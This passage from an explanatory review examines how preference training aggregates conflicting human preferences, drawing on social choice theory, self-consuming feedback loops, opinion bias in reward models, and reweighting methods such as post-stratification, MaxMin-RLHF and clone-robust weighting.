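Arrow's theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, shows that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

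- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- The rule does not simply copy one person's ranking.

The Borda count violates the second condition. It satisfies the first, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, and it does not simply copy one person's ranking.

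*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to preference training. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly, because the rules Arrow studied combine rankings of a fixed set of options, while preference training fits numerical rewards to uncertain choices. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) also warns that differences between the two settings affect how such theorems should be interpreted. Gârbacea still draws the broader lesson that no method of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.

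That lesson seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that fair aggregation is impossible. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. It doesn't count against majority rule when there are only two answers, and it doesn't apply if each user can have a different answer.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't explain every failure of reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a case in which every annotator prefers one answer but the reward model scores the other higher. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong if that improves the fit to others. Arrow's theorem doesn't force this mistake, because a model that could score each answer independently would score the unanimously preferred one higher.

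### When a minority cares more

Pooling labels also obscures how strongly people feel. Suppose group B comes to detest answer 1 and now chooses it once in a thousand comparisons instead of once in five. The pooled share for answer 1 falls only from 69% to 63%, so answer 1 still gets the higher reward. But if the size of each group's own reward gap measures how much it cares, answer 2 is now better on average, because the weighted average of the two gaps is −0.53.

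Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority needs this information to tell whether they can afford college. After training on everyone's labels, the chatbot mentions the grants less often.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how large such losses can be. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the satisfaction they might have had. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and that

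P(a person prefers a to b) = σ(k(u(a) − u(b))).

Here u is that person's own utility, and k measures how closely choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the one they value more 73% of the time if k is 1, and 99.3% of the time if k is 5. A larger k makes each label more reliable but reveals less about how strong the preference is, since even mild preferences start to produce nearly certain choices.

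If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. This is about 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.5 for k = 5.

For example, suppose k = 5 and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. People in the minority almost always choose the special answer, and people in the majority choose against it 62% of the time. Their combined choices split almost exactly 50/50 on every comparison. The pooled labels therefore give almost no information about which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

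Training with a single reward can do worse than this limit. Without a KL restriction, which caps how far the model may move from the reference model, the distortion grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to the square of k. With the restriction, it can grow exponentially. An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in both cases. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and it has no reward model.

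The exponential result depends on an unusual setup. Most of the labels compare two answers with a third that the reference model almost never produces, so they provide little information about how the first two compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the problem would be as bad if the comparisons matched the reference model's usual output. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, with the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", which suggests that typical losses may be much smaller.

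The losses were modest in an experiment with real ratings. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used ratings they had held back to measure satisfaction. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more satisfaction. But the experiment covered only four coffees, and people may feel much more strongly about other disagreements.

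### Whose opinions models express

The theory shows what training can do to a minority's preferences, but not whose opinions real models end up with. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of different groups of people. After preference training, the models' answers shifted towards those of liberal, richer and more educated people. Xiao and colleagues report that the models also often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion. That fits preference collapse, but a survey of finished models can't show which part of training caused it. Those models are also several generations old.

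Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied a similar test to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities. Elle then measured how close these probabilities were to the answers of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and made the same kind of comparison for the people in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings.

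In Elle's tests, the match varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the reward models tended to match the same groups best. In the survey data, the average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. Telling the reward models which group to represent didn't remove these differences.

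This looks different from the earlier finding about educated liberals, but the two studies tested different kinds of model. Elle's measure may also favour groups whose members disagree. A reward model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% is closer to a group in which 40% say yes than to one in which 95% do, even though it leans the same way as the second group. If the reward models' scores are close together, some of the apparent agreement with particular groups may reflect divided opinion within those groups.

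Röttger and colleagues (2024), whom Elle cites, object more broadly to giving surveys to language models because models may refuse to answer or answer inconsistently, and small changes to a prompt's format can change the response. Scoring fixed answers with a reward model avoids refusals, but wording may still affect the scores. In Christian and colleagues' tests, for example, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed how many reward models favoured common words. A preferred survey answer also may not predict what a chatbot says when someone asks for advice.

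All seven of Elle's reward models date from 2023, so the results can't show whose opinions today's leading models favour. The results are better evidence that reward models from different developers can share a bias, so switching from one to another might not remove it.

### The case for majority rule

Following the majority can be better than reproducing people's disagreements in a model's output. In the 70/30 example, if the model randomly gives answer 1 to 69% of users and answer 2 to the rest, only 57% of users get the answer they would have chosen. With β = 0.1, that share rises to 69%. It rises from 65% to 90% in group A but falls from 39% to 20% in group B. If everyone has to use the same model and each mismatch matters equally, giving nearly everyone the same answer serves more people.

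The argument is stronger when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the 69% is the share of annotators who get a factual question right. A model that matched them would be wrong 31% of the time, while the model with β = 0.1 would almost always be right. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pooled rewards rank answers correctly if people's judgments differ from an answer's average utility only by random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But pooling doesn't help if most annotators share the same misconception. If 69% of them were wrong, optimisation would make the model almost certain to repeat the error.

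The Borda count can also be reasonable when it overrides a majority. In the colour example, two of the five people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, although critics object that this can reward blandness. Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators can already have a reason to misreport their preferences under the Borda count, and they would have an obvious reason to exaggerate if stronger feelings counted for more.

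Majority rule is easier to accept when different people lose each time. Suppose a developer settles three questions of style, and 30% of users are in the minority on each. Fewer than 3% of users lose all three times if the minorities are unrelated, but 30% do if the same people are always in the minority. Gârbacea makes a similar point about users whose tastes are unusual in several ways at once. Voters who keep losing can see the result and campaign against it, but users may never learn that annotators' preferences decided how the model writes. Those annotators also may not represent the people using the model.

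## How model outputs feed the next round of training

When people publish a model's output, developers may train later models on it. People mostly publish the outputs they like, so their preferences can influence the training data again in every round.

### Keeping one image in four

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how users' choices enter training data through the image generator Midjourney. A user types a prompt, Midjourney produces four images, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images. A generator trained on JourneyDB learns to produce more images like the ones Midjourney's users picked, even though its developer never sees the rejected images or fits a reward model.

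In their mathematical version, the current model produces output x with probability p(x). It generates K candidates, and a person picks one, with each candidate's chance proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns to imitate the picks. If K is very large, the result is

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under p).

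After t rounds, the odds between two outputs are multiplied by exp(t × the reward gap). Preference training with a KL coefficient β of 1/t has exactly the same effect. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to training with β = 0.1, which turned a 69% preference into 99.97% of the output in the 70/30 example. A series of developers could amplify a preference this much even if none of them ran preference training.

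Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the first model can reach. The rise stops only when the variance is zero, which means that everything the model still produces has the same top reward. Outputs that tie for first place survive in their original proportions, so the model need not repeat a single output. But anything people like even slightly less eventually vanishes.

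The team tested this on small images of ten kinds of object, with a classifier standing in for human taste. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds. They then rewarded confidence in any of the ten classes, a rule not designed to favour any of them. The classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, presumably because some classes were easier for the classifier to recognise.

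### When people's tastes differ

Ferbach and colleagues give everyone the same reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let people differ. With a large pool of candidates, their update is

p_next(x) ∝ p(x) · Q(x),

where Q(x) is the average of e^u, and u is how much a randomly chosen person likes x. The model still ends up producing only the outputs with the highest Q.

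Suppose two answers start with equal shares and Q is 1.2 times as high for the first. Its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, so its share is 55% after one round, 86% after 10 and 97% after 20. The share grows more slowly when people choose from smaller pools. If they all had the same mild preference and chose between only two candidates at a time, it would be 71% after 10 rounds.

This is mostly repeated selection, though it looks like cumulative advantage. The same is true when a company keeps giving work to annotators who agree with its researchers. Even if the better-liked answer started with only 10% of the output, it would overtake the other one in the thirteenth round.

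If people like an answer more because it is common, the loop compounds its lead. Suppose two equally good answers start at 55% and 45%, and typicality bias adds 0.1 × log p(x) to each answer's reward, where p(x) is the answer's current share. Each round then raises the odds to the power 1.1. The leader's share grows to 63% after 10 rounds, 79% after 20 and 97% after 30. The other answer would have won if it had started ahead. In a standard Pólya urn, the leader's share does not grow systematically like this.

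Averaging e^u also gives strong preferences a lot of weight. Suppose 80% of people give answer A a utility of 0.5 and answer B a utility of 0, while the other 20% give A 0 and B 2. Q is then 1.52 for A and 2.28 for B, so B takes over even though 80% of people prefer A.

That result depends on a questionable assumption. Zhao and colleagues draw the personal part of each candidate's utility independently, as if a different person had judged each one. But a Midjourney user judges all four images by the same taste. If each person in the example compares a large pool of candidates by their own taste, A's share settles at about 62% and neither answer disappears. As an answer becomes rarer, the people who want it still find it in the pool and pick it. Whether the loop eliminates a minority's favourite may therefore depend on whether people in that minority choose for themselves from full sets of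 candidates.

### Mixing in original data

Developers can limit the drift by including some original data in every round. If α is the original data's share, the update becomes

p_next = α · p_original + (1 − α) · (distribution of the picks).

In the example with a Q ratio of 1.2, if 20% of each round's data comes from the original even mix, the favoured answer's share settles near 66% instead of approaching 100%. With 5% original data it settles at 87%, and with 1% at 97%.

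Mixing also makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in Q. Without it, two answers with equal Q stay at 50% each, but if one answer's Q is 1.001 times the other's, its share eventually approaches 100%, though it takes about 4,600 rounds to reach 99%. With 20% original data, the same ratio raises its share only to 50.1%.

For small pools, Zhao and colleagues can guarantee that the process settles only if α, the share of original data, is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the guarantee requires more than three-quarters of the data to be original. They leave open what happens below that threshold, so a smaller share may well be enough.

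Keeping the original data at a fixed share of the training set matters. Earlier work had shown that keeping old data prevents collapse when nobody selects the new samples. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider developers who keep all their old data but add only the synthetic samples closest to a narrow target. They prove that variety still shrinks to zero, at least for bell-shaped data that start near the target. If each round adds a batch as large as the original data, the original data make up 9% of the total after ten rounds and 1% after 99.

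The results for images were less clear. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images a model still covers. After ten rounds, selecting the images closest to the centre of a skewed reference sample gave lower recall than random selection on one dataset (0.35 against 0.48), but higher recall on two others.

All these theories are simplified. The main results in Ferbach et al. and Zhao et al. assume that each new model learns the distribution of the picks perfectly, that tastes stay the same from round to round, and that everything except the fixed original share comes from the previous model. On the web, people keep writing new text and old pages stay online. The original data are also not neutral. If pretraining gave one view a 90% share because its supporters were over-represented online, mixing that data back in preserves the imbalance.

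### Models that learn from each other

Developers already train models on other models' output, as they did with the DCLM classifier and Olmo 3 Think. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that each train on a mixture of real data and curated output from both. They prove that both models stabilise if every round contains enough real data. More curation always brings a model trained in isolation closer to its users' preferences, but it can move a model further from them when there are two.

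Suppose users' picks make a captioning model one point more accurate but also one point less detailed. An image model trained on those captions starts producing vaguer pictures, and training the captioning model on those pictures lowers its accuracy by two points, leaving it one point less accurate than if users had picked nothing. The numerical example in the paper is less convincing, because with its numbers, repeated training would move the models away from the stable point instead of towards it.

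The team also tested two image generators, one rewarded for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Adding 2,000 curated images to each round of the warm model's training raised its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was higher, probably because some of the extra images reflected the opposite taste. Two small language models, one summarising articles and the other paraphrasing short texts, showed no such reversal. After training only on each other's output, both scored about the same as before on their own tasks.

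These results suggest that a small developer's users may have little influence over its model if most of the training text comes from larger companies' models. But having several models can also help if they are different enough. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found a benefit when models trained on different data were retrained on their collective output.

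### Citing what everyone cites

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied parts of the loop separately. One part is whether models recommend things that are already popular. Academic citations are a good place to check this because databases record each paper's citation count.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper actually had. It suggested about 275,000, and the team could match 43% of them to real publications. About 90% of the matched references were among the most cited 10% of publications in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the proportion in the papers' actual reference lists.

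A model may recall famous papers more accurately, which would make the matched references look more popular than the full set. To check this, the team compared the matched references with an equal number of the most cited references from each paper's real list. GPT-4o's references still had more citations.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten newer models. The median citation count of their real references ranged from 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias because human authors' reference lists also contain many heavily cited papers, since a paper with 1,000 citations appears in 1,000 lists. Comparing models' references with those lists is more informative. Models don't amplify every inequality. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports earlier findings that biases by gender, ethnicity and country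 were weaker in models' suggestions than in human authors' citations.

If scientists adopted GPT-4o's suggestions, famous papers would get an even larger share of citations than they do now. Later models would then train on papers that cite those famous papers more often, completing the kind of loop Merton described. But Algaba and colleagues measured the model's suggestions, not what scientists went on to cite. They also tested the model without a search tool. Many researchers now use systems that look papers up, and these may have a different bias depending on how they rank results.

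### Writing that becomes more alike

Models also affect the text that people publish under their own names. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several controlled studies. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays by different people became more similar when they wrote with a preference-trained model. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more like one another. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), writing converges even when people use models from different companies.

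The size of this effect is uncertain. Many researchers measure similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this measure responds to length first. Some texts may therefore look more alike partly because they are about the same length.

A model's suggestions can affect the opinions people express as well as their style. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combined interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the model's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the opinions it had suggested. They did not notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A developer who later collects such text from the web may count it as independent evidence of what people think.

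### Do people's own views shift?

The curation theories assume that tastes stay fixed. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, instead study what happens when a model learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the model. In their theory, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number, and each user regularly gets new evidence. The model combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user told the model.

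Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. The group almost surely fails to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for early errors to outweigh all the new evidence, because a piece of evidence counts for more after each round trip. This is cumulative advantage in the strict sense, since the errors gain weight by being early. Below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth.

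Having millions of users doesn't guarantee that the condition for lock-in holds. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually trust each source less as the group grows, and if λ₁ falls in inverse proportion to the number of users, a larger group doesn't make lock-in more likely. Fact-checking and other sources of evidence also counteract lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, another copy summarised the group's beliefs, and the agents consulted the summary before updating their own beliefs. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since the agents' instructions specified how much to trust the summary. All the agents were also the same model, so they may have drifted towards opinions that model already tended to produce.

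The study's real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations on a site that gave free access to ChatGPT's models. The team extracted concepts from users' messages in about 740,000 conversations and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates the team could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and their main measure was not (p = 0.07).

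Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have started using the site for different purposes when a new version arrived. The data cover the subjects people raised but not their beliefs, so two users who argued opposite sides of the same question could count as similar. The data also don't show that an update had its effect because the new version had learned from users' earlier beliefs.

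That last link, from shifted opinions to the next model and back to people, has so far appeared only in theory and simulations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments with their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers people see. Either method could test whether opinions move towards a model's output. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to train separate models on what each group wrote afterwards, then check whether the difference between the groups grows in the next round.

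## Correcting the balance by reweighting

Training normally adds up the model's errors over every click, label or comparison. Developers can change the balance of influence by multiplying some of those errors by larger weights than others. When the imbalance came from selection, the right weights can undo much of it, but only if the developer knows how the selection worked.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

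Suppose 200 of a site's 1,000 listeners would give a song five stars and the other 800 would give it one star. Its true average is 1.8. If half of the fans rate it but only 5% of the others do, the site gets 100 five-star ratings and 40 one-star ratings, which average 3.9. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating's weight by its propensity, the probability that it would appear in the data. Each fan's rating then counts as 2 ratings and each other listener's as 20, which restores the average to 1.8.

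Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used this method to train recommenders. If δ(u, i) is the error in predicting user u's rating of item i, and P(u, i) is that rating's propensity, training minimises

(1/(users × items)) Σ δ(u, i)/P(u, i),

where the sum runs over the ratings in the data. A rating appears with probability P and counts as 1/P when it does, so on average it counts exactly once. The sum therefore estimates the error over all ratings, including the missing ones, without bias. This works only if every rating has some chance of appearing.

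The team tested the method on 300,000 song ratings that Yahoo users had chosen to give. To check the predictions, they used ratings from 5,400 users who had each judged ten randomly chosen songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, 290 online workers rated coats, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. Weighting may have helped more with the songs because the team had better propensities for them. They used 5% of the random ratings to work out how much more likely people were to rate songs they liked. For the coats, they had to predict propensities from details such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour.

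Search engines can measure propensities by experiment. For a week, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with a random one from the first 21. Comparing how often people clicked the same result in different positions gave an estimate of how visible each position was. Live users then saw a mix of results from two rankers, one trained with the resulting weights and one without. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

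The main drawback is instability. A click with a propensity of 1% counts as 100 clicks, so a few accidental ones can distort the result. In simulations with little data, the unweighted ranker did better. Developers can limit the problem by setting a minimum propensity, but this brings back some of the bias. In the same simulations, overestimating small propensities was fairly harmless, but underestimating them could make the rankings much worse.

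For votes on forum posts, the propensities are mostly unknown because the preference datasets lack view counts. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls estimating propensities for exposure bias an open problem. Even accurate propensities wouldn't remove herding, because they correct only for how many people saw a comment.

### Matching annotators to a population

With paid annotators, developers can find out who supplied the labels and compare them with a census. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the usual method from survey research, called post-stratification, which gives everyone in group s the weight

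w = (group's share of the population)/(group's share of the annotators).

In the 70/30 example, 90% of group A's choices and 20% of group B's favour answer 1. If group B supplies only 50 of 1,000 annotators, 86.5% of the labels favour answer 1 without weights. The correct weights, 0.30/0.05 = 6 for group B and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for group A, bring the figure back to 69%.

This correction makes the estimate noisier, because 50 people now determine 30% of it. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

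(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(50 × 6² + 950 × 0.737²) ≈ 430.

If opinions vary about equally within each group, the weighted result is about as reliable as one from a fair sample of 430 people. If the developer instead recruited another 357 people from group B, the sample would match the population without weights, and the result would be as reliable as one from a fair sample of 1,357 people.

Reweighting also relies on the 50 recruits resembling the rest of group B. If they are all English-speaking graduates who found the work on a freelancing site, multiplying the weight of their labels by six gives more influence to English-speaking graduates rather than to group B as a whole.

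Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a more elaborate method from citizens' assemblies in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas for seven traits, including age, education and religion, to match American adults. An algorithm then drew random panels from the people in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, while keeping the least likely person's chance of selection as high as possible. With each quota within 10% of its target, the largest possible panel had 145 members.

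The team trained Llama models either on one panel's ratings alone or on everyone's ratings, with each person weighted by their chance of selection. They also kept prolific raters from counting more than others. They evaluated the models using 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans wrote. Models trained on the weighted ratings did better than those trained on unweighted ratings, and models trained on the single panel's ratings did best. The differences were larger for larger models.

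Sana and colleagues conclude that developers should make the annotators representative from the start instead of correcting the data later. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because both the panel and the weighted version used ratings PRISM had already collected. They also prove that the weighted training objective is the average of the objectives for all possible panels, so the single panel may have done better by chance, because of who was drawn.

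Even perfect population weights wouldn't change much for group B's users. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives answer 1 more than 99.9% of the time with or without the weights, because answer 1 really is more popular.

A developer could go beyond correcting the sample and give the two groups equal weight, deliberately giving group B more influence than its size would. The share of labels favouring answer 1 then falls to 55%, and at β = 0.1 the model still gives answer 1 about 88% of the time. Answer 1 is still favoured because group A's members choose it more consistently than group B's members reject it.

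### Serving the worst-off group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can keep adjusting them to help whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward r_u for each group u and then train the model to maximise

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that reward. As *MPO* (2025) points out, this is still a form of reweighting. It is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make that sum as small as possible.

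The developer doesn't need to know in advance which annotators belong to which group. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. In the team's tests, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. But this was an easy case, because GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, the two groups had contrasting instructions, and the team set the method to look for two groups.

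In tests with the same simulated annotators, a single reward model served the minority poorly. It predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. By the minority's standards, a language model trained on that reward beat the original model only 45% of the time, compared with 60% for the maximin model. Two other pairs of groups gave similar results. Each comparison used only 50 questions, so a 15-point difference is seven or eight answers, but the minority did better under maximin in all three.

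The majority lost little or nothing in these tests, probably because the groups' preferences were often compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. In the 70/30 example, however, any gain for one group is a loss for the other.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimization. They minimise the largest loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices. After each example, the algorithm updates the group's weight by

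new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss),

where η sets the speed, with a further adjustment so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. Groups with high losses thus gain weight until the model serves them better.

If both groups in the 70/30 example have to share one set of answers, this method leads the model to predict a 50% chance of each choice. The two groups' losses are equal at that point, and leaning towards one group raises the loss for the other. The result would be the same if group B made up 1% of the population.

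But Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, so their model can learn a different answer for each group. The weights then help mainly with groups whose preferences are harder to learn. Simulations with two groups support this. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights based on size did nearly as well as the adaptive ones. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, the fixed weights had no effect, while the adaptive ones still helped.

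The team also trained a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Adaptive weights improved predictions for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a lack of data would not explain its position. But the training pairs always treated a country's most common answer as the preferred one, so the data had lost the preferences of everyone who answered differently before any weighting began.

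Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on the worst-off group can also make the average worse. They suggest a compromise between the two aims but don't specify how to set it.

### Comparing one group's score with another's

A deeper problem with maximin is that the developer has to decide which group is worst off. In the 70/30 example, group A's score for answer 1 is 2.20 higher than its score for answer 2, and group B's is 1.39 lower, but the labels do not determine the zero point of either group's scale.

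Suppose the developer centres each group's scores on zero. Group A's scores for the two answers are then 1.10 and −1.10, and group B's are −0.69 and 0.69. With an even split between the answers, each group's average score is zero, and any other split pushes one group's average below zero. Maximin therefore chooses the even split.

Now suppose the developer gives answer 2 a score of zero for everyone. If q is answer 1's share of the output, group A averages 2.20q and group B averages −1.39q. Group B has the lower average whenever answer 1 appears, so the model gives answer 2 practically every time. If the developer instead gives answer 1 a score of zero, the model gives answer 1 practically every time, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

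| Method | Group A's weight | Answer 1's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, group B supplies 5% of annotators | 95% | over 99.99% |
| Population weights | 70% | 99.97% |
| Equal group weights | 50% | 88% |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 43% | 50% |
| Maximin, scores centred on zero | 39% | 50% |
| Maximin, answer 2 fixed at zero | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Maximin, answer 1 fixed at zero | 100% | over 99.99% |

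One reasonable choice of zero is each group's average score under the reference model, so that training maximises the smallest improvement. Any change from the reference model's proportions then makes one group worse off, so the rule preserves whatever lead an answer had from pretraining. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the split is again even, but if it gives answer 1 90% of the time, answer 1 stays at 90%.

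Better data can solve part of this problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per annotator can't reveal which answer a more egalitarian rule should choose. An even split of labels could mean that nobody cares or that two groups feel strongly in opposite directions. Under certain assumptions about people's reward functions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish these cases. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But even a developer who knows how strong everyone's preferences are has to decide what counts as being equally well off.

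### Near-copies of an answer

The mix of answers in the comparisons can also skew a reward model, even if the annotators are perfectly representative. Language models often produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding such near-copies can change the scores that standard reward training produces, even though the copies add almost no information about what people want.

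For example, suppose annotators compare descriptions of Paris that focus on art, romance or food. Sixty percent rank them art, romance, food; 25% rank them romance, food, art; and 15% rank them food, romance, art. Romance beats art 40% of the time and food 85% of the time, for a total of 1.25. Art beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.20. Since the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, romance comes first.

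If the developer adds a second, nearly identical description about romance, and people choose between the two copies at random, each copy's total rises by 0.5, to 1.75. Art's total rises by 0.6, to 1.80, because art usually beats romance, so art now comes first. Copying an answer gives extra weight to comparisons with that answer, which can help its rivals.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then multiply each comparison by the weights of the two answers compared. In one example, three answers are at three corners of a square, and the top-right answer has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added beside it, the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375, and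 the other two weights barely change.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator. Under standard training, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when near-copies were added. With the new weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the rewards. They built the test to show the problem and do not claim that it happens often.

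Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the method depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. The proof assumes that people value nearby answers similarly, but adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely changing its wording. A strange answer could also get a large weight because nothing similar is around it, just as the copy in the square got far more weight than the original because it was closer to the empty part.

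Still, this kind of weighting could interrupt one form of compounding. If a model's most common answer appears as many near-copies in the next round of comparisons, it does so because it was already common. When the near-copies share the weight of one answer, repetition alone doesn't increase that answer's influence on the new reward model.

### Choosing whose labels to collect next

If a developer can still collect labels, it can spend its budget on people whose preferences the data represent badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer that uses an AI model to guess everyone's labels and can afford to replace only some of the guesses with human ones. They define person i's utility, U_i, as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels, and choose which labels to buy by maximising

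Σ w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ/ρ.

Here w_i is the importance the developer gives to each person, and ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments. With ρ = 1, an improvement counts equally whoever gets it. A lower ρ gives priority to people whose labels are currently less accurate. With ρ = −5, reducing the error for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same reduction for someone at 0.87.

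The developer can't know how wrong a guess is before buying the real label, so Ding and colleagues estimate the error using other, mostly larger models. If the first model gives an answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the others give it 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If they all give it 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. The algorithm repeatedly selects the label with the largest expected benefit to buy next.

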